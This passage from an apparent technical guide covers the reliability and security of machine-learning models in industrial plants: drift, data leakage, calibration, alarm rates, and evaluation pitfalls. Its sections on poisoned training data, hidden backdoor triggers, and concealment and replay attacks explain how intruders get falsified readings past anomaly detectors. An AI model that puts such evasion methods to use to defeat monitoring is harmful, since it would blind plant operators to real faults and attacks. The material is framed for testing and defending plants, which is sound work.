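Even a model that stays within its range can become inaccurate through drift, which ordinary wear can cause. *BALLAST* (2026), which proposes a defence for control systems built around a learned model of the process, treats the gradual loss of pump efficiency as a normal operating condition. In its simulation, the model needed retraining once its equipment parameters were wrong by more than about 15%. That threshold comes from one simulated system, so operators of other plants would need to determine their own.

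Drift can be hard to see. Suppose a supplier changes an ingredient and the tank produces 10% more by-product. At 60 °C the true value rises from 36 to 39.6, while the soft sensor still shows 38. Its reading used to be 2 too high and is now 1.6 too low, so operators who track only the size of the error would think the soft sensor had improved. The signed error has changed by 3.6, which is easy to spot if somebody plots it for each laboratory result.

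A failing fault predictor gives less direct signs, such as breakdowns without warning, or rising scores on machines that technicians then find healthy. A sudden jump on one channel may just be a sensor or cable fault. According to *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), such faults are the main cause of false alarms in condition monitoring.

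The shortage of recorded failures limits testing as well as training. If a model catches all five failures in its test set, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, because a model with that miss rate would catch all five about 5% of the time. Catching 30 out of 30 lowers this upper limit to about 10%, and lowering it to 1% requires catching about 300 out of 300. These figures assume the failures are independent, so five breakdowns from one faulty batch of parts provide less evidence than five unrelated ones.

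A model trained on a single example of a fault may learn the background noise in that recording instead of the fault, according to the condition-monitoring study. Chigullapally and colleagues suggest using generative models to turn a few defective samples into hundreds of realistic variations. This can help an inspection model tolerate small differences between images, but images generated from three cracks don't show what other cracks look like, so generated images don't belong in the test set.

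Labels cause a less obvious problem because they often come from maintenance records, which show what technicians did, not what condition the machine was in. If the plant replaces the tank's heating element every April and records each replacement as a failure, a model can score well by predicting a failure every April. If technicians replace worn-looking elements before they fail, the records label some of the worst elements as healthy. Vieira and colleagues mention a medical parallel, in which models predicted high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it.

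One sign of this problem is a sharp drop in the model's score when the maintenance schedule changes, or when an engineer removes dates and work orders from its inputs. The better remedy is to inspect the parts technicians remove and label them by their actual condition.

### Overconfidence

A predicted 2% chance of failure is useful only if about 2% of the cases given that prediction fail. A model whose probabilities match outcomes this way is calibrated. If a missed failure costs $25,000 and a wasted inspection costs $500, as above, raising an alarm is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeds about 2%. Suppose a group of machines has a 5% chance of failing, but the model predicts 0.5%. Nobody inspects them, and the expected cost of failures is $1,250 per machine. Raising alarms would have cost about $475 per machine in wasted inspections.

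Many models make more confident predictions as their inputs become less like the training data. Logistic regression, a common method for fault prediction, calculates a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the inputs. As one input moves far outside its training range, $z$ usually becomes very large or very negative, and the probability approaches 1 or 0. A confident prediction is therefore no evidence that the training data included similar cases.

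Soft sensors have a version of this problem. An engineer might report the by-product estimate as accurate to within 3.3, twice the root-mean-square error. Between 40 and 70 °C, the true value always falls within that margin. At 90 °C, the estimate is off by 10, about three times the stated margin.

### Test sets that share machines with the training set

Some high test scores are wrong because of data leakage, in which flaws in the data or the test create a link between inputs and answers that won't exist in service. For example, if a developer cuts vibration recordings into short segments and shuffles them, segments from the same machine end up in both the training and test sets. The model can then score well by recognising the machine and repeating the label it learned for that machine.

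Vieira and colleagues measured the effect on bearings, the parts that support rotating shafts. They kept each trained model fixed and changed only the test recordings. Earlier comparisons had changed the training set as well, so a lower score might have come from having fewer bearings to learn from. The study measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the model ranks a random recording with a given fault above a random one without it. Guessing scores 50%. The ranges below cover three ways of presenting the vibration signal to the model.

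| Source of the test recordings | Paderborn dataset | Case Western Reserve dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Bearings the model had never seen | 54–77% | 63–64% |
| Training bearings at a different speed or load | 87–92% | 99.8–100% |
| Repeat runs of training bearings under the same conditions | 99–100% | Not tested |
| Later parts of the training recordings | 99–100% | 100% |

A model can look perfect when tested on bearings from its training data, yet be close to guessing on new ones. The size of this effect varies. On a third dataset, from Ottawa, sharing bearings between training and test data added only 3 to 6 points, while sharing recordings added 10 to 13. The low Case Western scores also came from models trained on only one bearing for each type of fault. In separate tests on that dataset, with more training bearings and none shared, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) reached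 85% and a neural network reached 75%.

The problem is still common. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025, all reporting results above 94%. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, one did not explain its split, and none used separate bearings for training and testing. Chigullapally and colleagues cite a fault-diagnosis model that scored 98% on the Case Western data. A buyer who doesn't know how its developers split the data can't tell how much of that score comes from recognising individual bearings rather than diagnosing faults.

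Leakage can also lead a plant to choose the wrong model. Vieira and colleagues built an artificial dataset on which no model could exceed 90.3% accuracy without leakage. When the same bearings appeared in the training and test sets, logistic regression exceeded that limit and looked better than a small decision tree. On unseen bearings the tree was better, provided the training data included at least four bearings.

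Moving a model to a different machine is harder still. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, trained one large model on ten public bearing datasets. It scored 99.40% when they mixed all ten and split them at random. When they held out one whole dataset at a time, accuracy was below 50% on nine of the ten and 63% on the other. Part of that drop comes from removing leakage between training and test data, and part from the difficulty of a new machine with new sensors. The model did better when it only had to tell faulty bearings from healthy ones, with 63% to 91% accuracy.

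Zou and colleagues gave the model five labelled local samples of each fault under up to three operating conditions. Accuracy rose from 20% to 96% on one held-out dataset, but only from 28% to 57% on another that covered many more conditions. Results on the second dataset also depended on which speeds were in the training data. The model scored 88% when the lowest speed was missing and 63% when the highest was missing.

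Good results on a simulator may not carry over to a real plant either. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* tested detectors of abnormal behaviour on a simulated process and a real plant, using disturbances built the same way for both. The detectors' performance on the simulation did not reproduce on the plant. The paper did not test fault predictors, but they also depend on the data resembling the plant.

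### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker who can alter the training data can cause many of these failures deliberately. The by-product soft sensor is an easy target because it depends on only two laboratory results. If an attacker changes the result at 70 °C from 49 to 43, the new line gives 61 at 90 °C, where the true value is 81, doubling the error from 10 to 20. A model with thousands of examples is harder to corrupt this way, although its alarm threshold may depend on far fewer. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites research in which attackers poisoned the calculation that sets the threshold.

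Crude poisoning makes a model worse overall, so a good test may reveal it. A backdoor, or hidden trigger, is designed to go undetected in testing. The attacker adds a particular pattern to some training examples and labels them with the output they want the pattern to trigger. The trained model works normally until the pattern appears in its live inputs.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) tested a backdoor attack on a fault detector for an electricity network. They simulated over-voltages and voltage drops throughout the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard test model of a 4.16 kV distribution network. The detector compares the network's readings with written descriptions of possible states and picks the closest description. Jean and Kuniyilh trained a second model alongside it to find the smallest changes to the readings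 that would make the detector report "no fault".

Jean and Kuniyilh assume an attacker who can reach the training data or the supply chain, knows part of the model's design, gets feedback on its errors during training, and controls some of the network's nodes. Someone who breaks into a plant's historian would rarely have this much access, but a dishonest supplier or contractor might. They report that the attack succeeded even when only 10% of the training data was poisoned, and that more poison made it stronger. The detector's accuracy on clean data fell from 0.87 to 0.84, a drop that would be hard for a buyer to notice without a clean version of the detector to compare.

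*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) gives a clearer success rate. Several participants trained a shared model on simulated engine data without pooling their records, and the attack came from within the group. The trigger, a single temperature reading at the last time step set 3.5 standard deviations below normal, worked in 94.9% of attempts on average. The attacked model's error on clean data was 16.86, against 16.59 for a model trained without the attack, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

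An unusually cold reading is a plausible sign that an engine is not close to failure, so the trigger uses a relationship the model needs anyway. That makes the trigger hard to find by looking for strange parameters, and tests on clean data won't find it. A tester could instead take examples of known faults, set one sensor at a time to an unusual but possible value, and see whether the warning disappears. This would probably catch a trigger in one reading but not one made of small changes to many readings. The plant therefore also needs to control who can change the training data and keep a protected copy for retraining.

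### Small changes to live inputs

An adversarial attack can flip a sound model's answer by making small changes to its live inputs that all push the score in the same direction. Suppose a fault predictor uses logistic regression with 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.2 or −0.2. If the attacker moves every input by a tenth of its normal spread in the direction that lowers the score $z$, then $z$ falls by $100 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 2$, which can cut the predicted chance of failure from 73% to 27%. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically changes $z$ by only 0.2.

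In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can use them to calculate the most effective changes to its inputs. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, but can build a substitute model, find changes that fool it, and try them on the real one. *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models* (2024), which deals with models that monitor the condition of structures, adds that engineers are used to noisy sensors and may overlook small manipulations.

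Most research on these attacks concerns models that choose between categories. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026), which studies learned models of heat and flow in nuclear plants, notes that attacks on models with continuous outputs remain largely unexplored. Soft sensors have continuous outputs, so a lack of published attacks on a particular soft sensor is little evidence that it is secure. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) had already shown the danger in a simulated chemical plant, where an attacker who could see every sensor and control signal added calculated errors to the measurements and drove the reactor to an unsafe state.

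### How far physics limits the attacker

An attacker who falsifies a plant's readings has to keep them consistent with each other, a constraint that an attacker who edits a photograph doesn't face. *ConAML* (2020) gives the example of a water treatment system whose pipes are laid out so that one meter must always read more than two others combined. False readings that break this rule are easy to reject, but an attacker who knows the rule can follow it. Even an approximate version of the rule is enough, because the plant allows for noise in its readings.

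The tank's energy balance shows how much protection such a rule can give. At 60 °C the tank needs about 2.4 kW to hold its temperature. If an intruder makes the temperature signal read 10 °C low, the controller heats the liquid to 70 °C while the screen shows 60 °C. The heater then uses 3.0 kW, 25% more than it should at 60 °C. If engineers know the heat loss to within 10%, a check on heater power will catch this, and in steady operation the largest error the intruder can hide is about 4 °C. But an intruder who can also falsify the power reading can hide the whole 10 °C.

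Published results broadly agree with this. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) reports that attacks weaken as the attacker controls fewer sensors. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) reports that constraints work well against attacks that ignore them, but that attacks designed with the constraints in mind still succeed. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) studies sensing through radio signals rather than a plant. It reports that attacks succeeded less often under constraints based on physics, so tests without such constraints may overstate the risk.

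*Adversarial Attacks on Leakage Detectors in Water Distribution Networks* (2023) points out that an attacker can avoid this problem by changing the physical system instead of the readings, because the resulting measurements then obey physics automatically. For example, an intruder might slightly open the tank's inlet valve. Every reading would be true, but the model might still produce a wrong result from them.

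Physical constraints therefore make attacks harder, mainly because the attacker must understand the process and control several signals at once, but nobody seems to have established how much harder in general. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* found no research that measured how far a strict conservation law reduces an attacker's options. A supplier who says that physics protects its model should name the relation, its tolerance, and the signals an attacker would need to falsify.

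### Evidence to require before relying on a model

The targets that CISA and its partners set for their fictional generator show how to test whether a model meets a business goal. One target is at least 30 days' warning of a failure, so a test should count only warnings that arrive at least that early. The press model described by Chigullapally and colleagues gives warnings "up to" a month ahead, so it would not necessarily meet this target.

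The supplier should begin by stating the operating range in terms the plant can check, such as load, speed, air temperature and type of fuel. Separate limits on each input aren't enough, because the training data may include high load and high air temperature but never both at once. The supplier should also state whether the range includes startup and shutdown.

The test data should then come from generators that the model has never seen, and from a later period than the training data. Neither split can replace the other because they test different things. The training and test periods should be at least 30 days apart, or data from the lead-up to a single failure could appear in both. An owner with only one generator can still split by time and treat each replacement component as a separate one. If records don't identify individual bearings, Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting by sensor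 location.

The supplier should report errors separately for each dangerous kind of failure, along with the number of independent failures behind each figure. In the Ottawa tests by Vieira and colleagues, a model set to catch 90% of faults gave false alarms on 7% to 9% of recordings for three kinds of fault, but on 46% for faults in the cage that holds the bearing's balls apart, a difference that an average would have hidden. The owner also has to replace "few false alarms" with a number, which depends on how often the model makes a prediction.

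Meeting the downtime target in a single year is weak evidence that the model works. Suppose the generator breaks down eight times in an average year, and each breakdown lasts about the same time. A 25% reduction in downtime then means six breakdowns, but random variation alone would give six or fewer in about 31% of years. A poor model could also meet the cost target for a while, because a model that seldom raises an alarm saves money on inspections until something breaks.

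The supplier should also show how predicted probabilities compare with actual failure rates for the unseen generators and the later period. If the model gives 1,000 cases a 2% chance of failure, about 20 should fail. For a soft sensor, the equivalent check is whether a 95% range contains the laboratory result about 95% of the time, including near the edges of the operating range.

Finally, the model should be able to withhold its output. The by-product soft sensor could show "no estimate" below 40 °C or above 70 °C. A model with many inputs needs a measure of how far their combination is from the training data. This measure can also catch some attacks. *CITADEL* (2026) detects jamming of industrial wireless networks. An attacker with full knowledge of its classifier got fewer than 2.2% of attack windows labelled as harmless, because the changes that fooled the classifier also made the signals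 different enough from the training data to exceed the rejection thresholds. Those changes were made to processed data, not broadcast by radio, so the result is encouraging but does not guarantee the same protection in a plant.

A supplier should report how often the model gives no result as well as how accurate its results are, since leaving out difficult cases can raise the model's accuracy. The owner also needs a plan for when the model gives no result. This might be a laboratory sample for the tank and a return to inspections at fixed intervals for the generator.

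## Anomaly detection without labelled faults

An anomaly detector needs only readings from normal operation, not recorded failures. It can therefore detect a fault or an attack that nobody has recorded before, but operators still have to find out what each alarm means.

### From readings to an alarm

A common detector is the autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress a set of readings into fewer numbers and then rebuild the readings from them. The compressed form is too small to hold everything, so training on normal data makes the network keep the patterns that the readings usually follow. When new readings break those patterns, the rebuilt values are inaccurate.

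Two readings from the mixing tank are enough to show the steps. Suppose the setpoint moves between 55 and 65 °C, so that the temperature averages 60 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C. By the tank's energy balance, the steady heater power then averages 2.4 kW with a standard deviation of 0.12 kW. Let $a$ be the temperature and $b$ the power, each measured in standard deviations from its average. In normal operation the two are nearly equal, so a tiny autoencoder can compress them into one number, $c = (a+b)/2$, and rebuild both as $c$. The residual is the difference between a reading and its rebuilt value, and the anomaly score is the average squared residual:

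$$s = \frac{(a-c)^2 + (b-c)^2}{2} = \frac{(a-b)^2}{4}$$

At 62 °C and 2.54 kW, the score is about 0.007. At 57 °C and 2.58 kW, the network reconstructs the readings as 60 °C and 2.40 kW, and the score is 2.25. Each of these two readings is ordinary on its own, but 2.58 kW is the normal power for a tank at 63 °C. The temperature sensor may be reading low, the insulation may have failed, or an intruder may have changed the signal.

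In the last step, the detector compares the score with a threshold. The detector examined in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* sets its threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the scores on its training data, so 0.5% of those scores exceed it. It averages the score over a window of recent readings to keep brief spikes from causing alarms. The window was 60 seconds on one water system and 45 minutes on another.

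### Statistical process control

Statistical process control is the older method of anomaly detection. Its simplest tool is a control chart, which raises an alarm when a reading is more than, say, three standard deviations from its average. For the tank, the limits would be 54 to 66 °C and 2.04 to 2.76 kW, so separate charts for temperature and power would miss the mismatch between 57 °C and 2.58 kW.

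Multivariate versions, which date from the early 1990s, do catch it. They use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the straight-line directions along which readings vary together. Hotelling's $T^2$ measures how far the readings have moved along those directions, and the squared prediction error measures how far they have moved away from them. The tiny autoencoder above is a PCA detector that uses only the squared prediction error. A full-sized autoencoder can also model curved relationships.

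That flexibility doesn't always help. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* compared detectors on data from a sodium test loop at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For seven of the nine disturbances, the best of four classical detectors flagged nearly every disturbed reading. The better of two neural detectors never flagged more than 12%. The comparison somewhat favours the classical detectors, because there were more of them and nobody tuned the neural detectors' settings. The loop also ran almost entirely in steady state. According to the paper, learned detectors should do better at plants that often start, stop or change product. Still, a supplier of a neural detector should be able to show that the detector beats PCA on the buyer's own data.

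What a detector measures also matters. One classical method in the same tests scored how fast readings change. It did no better than guessing when a sensor was off by a constant amount, because a constant offset doesn't affect the changes between readings. It also gave a frozen sensor a lower anomaly score than a healthy one. PCA caught the frozen sensor easily, so buying two cheap detectors that measure different quantities may be better than buying one elaborate detector.

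### How many alarms are real

A detector that makes one decision a minute makes 525,600 decisions a year. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 526 of them are false alarms. If two real events occur in the year and the detector catches 90% of such events, it raises 1.8 real alarms on average, and the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{1.8}{526 + 1.8} \approx \frac{1}{293}$$

or about one in 300. The workload is modest, at roughly one false alarm every two eight-hour shifts, although a control room with 50 such detectors would get 24 a shift. The bigger problem is that operators who have investigated hundreds of false alarms have good reason to ignore the next one. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could make only one false alarm in about 290,000 decisions.

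A false-positive rate means little unless the supplier also states how often the detector makes a decision. At one decision every 30 seconds, as in the sodium loop tests, a rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day. A high F1 score can also hide frequent false alarms. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.983 on a water-treatment dataset, but its detector wrongly flagged 342 of 16,496 normal sequences. At one decision a minute, that rate would produce about 30 false alarms a day. The F1 score is high partly because 45% of the test sequences were anomalous, a much larger share than a working plant would tolerate.

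Counting every flagged minute as a separate alarm overstates the burden, because false alarms tend to come in runs. In the concealment study, a detector left running on a water testbed for seven quiet hours raised two false alarms lasting ten minutes each. Grouping counts each run as one alarm. Persistence also removes the shortest runs, by raising an alarm only after several flagged decisions in a row. In the table below, the 526 flagged minutes are assumed to fall into runs that average ten minutes, with half the runs shorter than five minutes, and both rules are assumed to catch the same real events.

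| Alarm rule | False alarms a year | Share that are real | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged minute | 526 | 1 in 293 | None |
| One alarm per run | 53 | 1 in 30 | None |
| One alarm per run of at least five minutes | 26 | 1 in 16 | 4 minutes |

How much a plant can reduce false alarms by requiring two flagged minutes in a row depends on what causes them. If false flags were independent, this rule would cut false alarms to about one every two years. But a new recipe or a faulty cable lasts longer than two minutes and can cause consecutive false flags, so a supplier who assumes independence will overstate the reduction.

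Whether the delay is acceptable depends on the process. If the heater sticks fully on, a full tank warms by only 1.4 °C in four minutes. With 200 litres in the tank and the low-level interlock also not working, it warms by 14 °C, more than half the margin between the setpoint and the 85 °C trip. A five-minute rule also misses any event that lasts less than five minutes.

*Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) proposes that engine monitoring wait for five consecutive windows before raising an alarm, which is only about 2% of an engine's recorded history. For slow wear, a plant can wait even longer. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes a detector used in electricity production. The experts who received its alarms said that a ranked daily report reduced their alert fatigue, but a daily report would come too late for a heater that can reach its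 trip point in 70 minutes.

### Testbeds and the point adjustment rule

Few plants can publish recordings of attacks on themselves, so researchers mostly use testbeds. The best known is SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a room-sized plant in Singapore that treats five gallons of water a minute, according to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026). *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) describes its dataset as 51 signals recorded every second for 11 days, with seven days of normal operation and 36 attacks over the other four. Two other common datasets are WADI, from a water distribution testbed at the same university, and BATADAL, from a simulated town network with seven tanks and 11 pumps. SWaT's nine attacks a day are useful for research, but they make the share of alarms that are real far higher than it would be in service.

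Many published scores from these datasets depend on a rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any reading during an attack, the rule counts every reading in that attack as detected. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends the rule on the sensible grounds that operators care whether the detector caught an event, not how many times the score crossed the threshold. But the rule credits the detector with thousands of correct readings for one lucky hit, while still counting false alarms one reading at a time.

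Suppose a day of one-second readings contains one 30-minute attack, and a detector flags 0.17% of readings at random. It will probably flag about three of the 1,800 attack readings and 144 of the 84,600 normal ones, which gives an F1 score of 0.003. It also has a 95% chance of flagging at least one attack reading. If it does, point adjustment counts all 1,800 as detected, and the F1 score rises to 0.96.

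This happens with real data too. In *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), a detector that gave every reading a random score reached a point-adjusted F1 of 0.9613 on WADI while flagging 0.17% of readings. It outscored the best real detector in the study on both SWaT and WADI. *Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024) warns that a method can score well under point adjustment just because its output is noisy. High scores published before 2025 are therefore mostly of historical interest, unless the paper shows that it didn't use point adjustment.

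The newer scoring rules are better but still open to abuse. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) used them to score detectors with no skill on six benchmarks, not including SWaT. Under every rule, a single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the data series. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts, that figure rose to 98% for affiliation-F1, one of the popular newer rules. Rules based on precision and recall mostly held up. A buyer should therefore ask how many runs a supplier made before choosing which one to report.

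A re-evaluation on SWaT, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026), reports lower scores. It tested 11 detectors trained only on normal data, then repeated the tests with corrupted training data. The last column gives the worst result from those repeats.

| Detector | F1, clean training data | Attack readings missed | Lowest F1, corrupted training data |
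|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences of readings | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor (compares a reading with its nearest neighbours) | 0.88 | 14% | 0.22 |
| Autoencoder for single readings | 0.87 | 20% | 0.57 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 31% | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest (measures how easily random splits isolate a reading) | 0.73 | 42% | 0.73 |

Even these figures are probably optimistic. Ozbek and colleagues chose each detector's threshold using labelled attacks, which a plant without labelled faults doesn't have. For every detector except the sequence autoencoder, they also split the data at random, so readings taken a second apart could fall on opposite sides of the split.

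Results from working equipment are less encouraging. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* cites Hartung and colleagues' comparison of 30 methods, in which scores on two pilot plants were far below those usually published for a simulator, and no method was consistently best. Krasnikov, Meitz and colleagues (2026) studied machinery in full operation in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series*, and also warn that methods validated under simplified conditions often fail to generalise to industrial settings.

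### Contaminated baselines and changes of operating mode

A detector treats whatever is in its training data as normal. If a tank's inlet valve was leaking throughout the training period, the leak becomes part of the baseline, and the detector may raise an alarm when someone repairs the valve. An attacker can cause the same problem by poisoning the training data, but so can a mislabelled file or a fault that nobody noticed.

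Even slight contamination of the training data can make a detector much worse. When Ozbek and colleagues added attack readings equal to 1% of the normal training data, the sequence autoencoder's F1 score fell from 0.88 to 0.44. In a year of plant data, 1% is less than four days. PCA's F1 score fell by at most 0.045 in any test, probably because a few odd readings barely change the main directions in which thousands of others vary. A method that compares each reading with its nearest neighbours is more fragile, since one attack in the training data can make a similar one look normal. The test assumed the data used to set the thresholds was clean, so contamination throughout a plant's archive could do more harm.

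The opposite problem arises when the training data omits legitimate operating conditions. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) points out that a detector with no information about the current product may flag an ordinary changeover as an anomaly. Most false positives in the electricity deployment also came from conditions outside the training data.

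If the tank started making a second product at 70 °C for four hours a week, the two-reading detector would raise no alarm, because the heater power would still match the temperature. A control chart with limits at 54 and 66 °C would flag every minute of every run, or 12,480 minutes a year. A neural autoencoder with no training data at 70 °C might well do the same.

Adding the 70 °C runs to the training data would stop those alarms, but the detector might then miss a fault that heats a 60 °C batch to 70 °C. The better fix is to give the detector the current recipe as an input or train a separate baseline for each recipe. Plants sometimes silence alarms during changeovers instead, which leaves equipment unmonitored while its condition is changing fastest.

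### Falsified readings that look normal

An intruder who knows about a detector can falsify the readings it receives. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* assumes an attacker who is already disturbing the process and can alter some readings in transit from the PLCs to the supervisory system. Without concealment, the detector's recall (the share of time steps under attack that it flagged) was 0.68 on the WADI testbed.

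The best-informed attacker, who knew the detector's model and threshold, repeatedly picked the reading with the largest residual and adjusted it within its normal range until the score fell below the threshold. Changing four of the 82 readings cut recall to 0.12.

A second attacker knew only that the plant used this kind of detector. They recorded normal traffic, trained another autoencoder on it, and passed the disturbed readings through that network to make them look normal. Recall fell to 0.36 when the attacker could read every sensor but alter only those connected to one PLC, and to 0.45 when the attacker could read and alter only those sensors. Each false set of readings took about five milliseconds to compute. In a live test on the testbed, where the attacker could alter every reading, the detector caught four of five manipulations when they were not concealed and none when they were.

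The attacker can also replay readings from an earlier day. Replaying every sensor on the simulated BATADAL network reduced recall to zero. Replaying only some of them usually made detection easier, because the old readings no longer matched the live ones. The attacker had to replay about 40 of the 43 signals for the attack to work. In the sodium loop tests, no detector caught a replay at the 0.1% false-positive rate. This may be because the plant was in a steady state, so readings from an hour earlier would look much like the current ones.

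Some detectors fail against cruder attacks. Erba and Tippenhauer replaced each signal with its long-term average, which an operator looking at a chart would notice at once. Recall fell from 0.63 to 0.06 for a detector that analysed one sensor on SWaT. It fell from 0.47 to 0.0005 for a second detector, which used rules mined from BATADAL data, such as what should follow when a pump starts. With every signal constant, nothing seemed to start, so most of the rules never applied. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild the second detector from its published description, and the original might have done better, but the result still shows that a detector that uses rules doesn't necessarily check physics.

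### Detectors based on physical laws

The alternative is to check relationships that the process has to obey. *INVARLLM* (2024) lists examples for SWaT. One of them ties the rate at which a tank's level changes to the flows measured around it:

$$\frac{d(\text{level})}{dt} = C_1 \times \text{flow}_1 + C_2 \times \text{flow}_2$$

If an intruder overfills the tank and replays an old level signal, the flow readings no longer match the reported level. This check wouldn't work on the mixing tank, because it has no flow meters.

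Engineers usually have to write such checks separately for each plant. *PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) used a language model to write them. The model received a description of the BATADAL network and a year of normal data, proposed relationships, and tested each one on data not used to fit it. The finished detector was a list of about twenty formulas that an engineer can read and that run without the language model.

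With Claude Opus 5.5 as the model, the physical detector flagged 87% of the attack readings in the test data, compared with 35% for PCA and 33% for an autoencoder. In four of the attacks, the attackers concealed the effects by replaying or shifting readings. The physical detector's alarm was on for 82% to 99% of each of these attacks, while no statistical or neural detector exceeded 36%. In one of these attacks, the replayed pressures at a pumping station were inconsistent with the live pressure at the next station.

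Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues attribute the difference to normal variation. Tank levels and flows vary widely with daily demand, so a moderate false reading is small relative to the variation that a whole-network detector must allow for. The difference between two neighbouring pressures hardly varies, so the same false reading stands out there.

These results are promising, but they come from a simulated network, which follows hydraulic laws more closely than real pipes do. The organisers of the BATADAL competition also designed the concealment years before this detector existed. An attacker who has read the twenty formulas could try to satisfy them all. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues argue that this would require forging readings from well beyond the attacked equipment, but they did not test it. All the detectors largely missed one attack, in which the intruder altered a tank-level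 reading on its way to a controller while the level reported to operators stayed in its normal range.

The method also depends on testing the formulas against the plant's data. When the language model wrote them from the plant description alone, without testing and revising them, the formulas were sensible but too loose for this network. The F1 score dropped by 0.28, even though the software still fitted the constants to normal data.

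### Evidence to require before relying on a detector

The supplier should state the total number of false alarms per shift, after grouping, from all the detectors that one operator will watch. The figure should come from a quiet period at the buyer's own plant that is long enough to support it. If false alarms arrive independently, three weeks without one is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about one a week, but seven hours without one is very little evidence. Nobody should adjust the threshold during the trial.

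Detection delay should be reported separately, measured from the start of the fault to the moment the alarm reaches the operator, including any delay from averaging or persistence. The plant can then compare the slowest cases with the time available, which for a stuck heater on a full tank is 70 minutes minus the time an operator needs to reach the switch.

The supplier should report both figures separately for each operating mode, including each recipe, startup, shutdown and cleaning. If the supplier has no data for a mode, the detector should show that it isn't monitoring during that mode, or operators may assume that no alarm means no fault. The supplier should also explain how it checked the training period for faults, for example by comparing it with maintenance records.

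Engineers should then inject faults. During a batch of plain water, they could partly close the tank's outlet valve, hold the heater at the wrong power, or offset the temperature sensor by a few degrees. Adding faults to recorded data takes less work and allows many more tests, but the controller can't respond to a change in a recording, so the other readings won't move as they would in a real fault.

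Engineers can safely test the detector by falsifying live sensor readings if they alter only the copy that goes to the detector. They should try a constant value, a gradual offset and a replay, first on one sensor and then on every sensor connected to one PLC. The supplier should also attempt an attack that uses full knowledge of the detector. As with the simpler check on heater power, an intruder who can falsify both the temperature and power readings will probably escape detection. A plant that needs to catch this attack should install a measurement that the intruder can't reach over the network, such as a dial thermometer that an operator reads on each round.

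## Reinforcement learning for control and optimisation

A reinforcement-learning policy changes setpoints or valves directly, so the process starts to respond to a mistake before anyone has looked at it. With a soft sensor or an anomaly detector, a person receives the wrong information first and may notice the error.

### State, action, reward and return

At each time step $t$, the policy $\pi$ receives a state $s_t$, such as the mixing tank's temperature and level, and selects an action $a_t$, such as the heater power for the next three minutes. The process moves to a new state, and the designer's formula gives a reward $r_t$. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

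$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over all the runs the policy might produce, so a policy can have a high expected return and still do very badly in a few runs.

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to future rewards. A policy that acts every three minutes makes 480 decisions a day. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a saving one day later counts for only 0.8% of its value, so training barely rewards heating the tank tonight to avoid tomorrow's high prices. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the same saving counts for 62%.

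This framework, the Markov decision process, assumes that the state contains everything needed to predict what happens next, but plants rarely measure that much. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) studies a heating network at the ETA Research Factory, an industrial testbed. Each of the network's heat stores has three temperature sensors. Because the water settles in layers, three sensors are too few to show how much heat a store holds.

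### Comparison with model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) is the established way to plan ahead. At each step it uses an explicit model, such as the tank's energy balance, to find the cheapest sequence of actions that stays within stated limits over the next few hours. It applies the first action, takes new readings and repeats the calculation.

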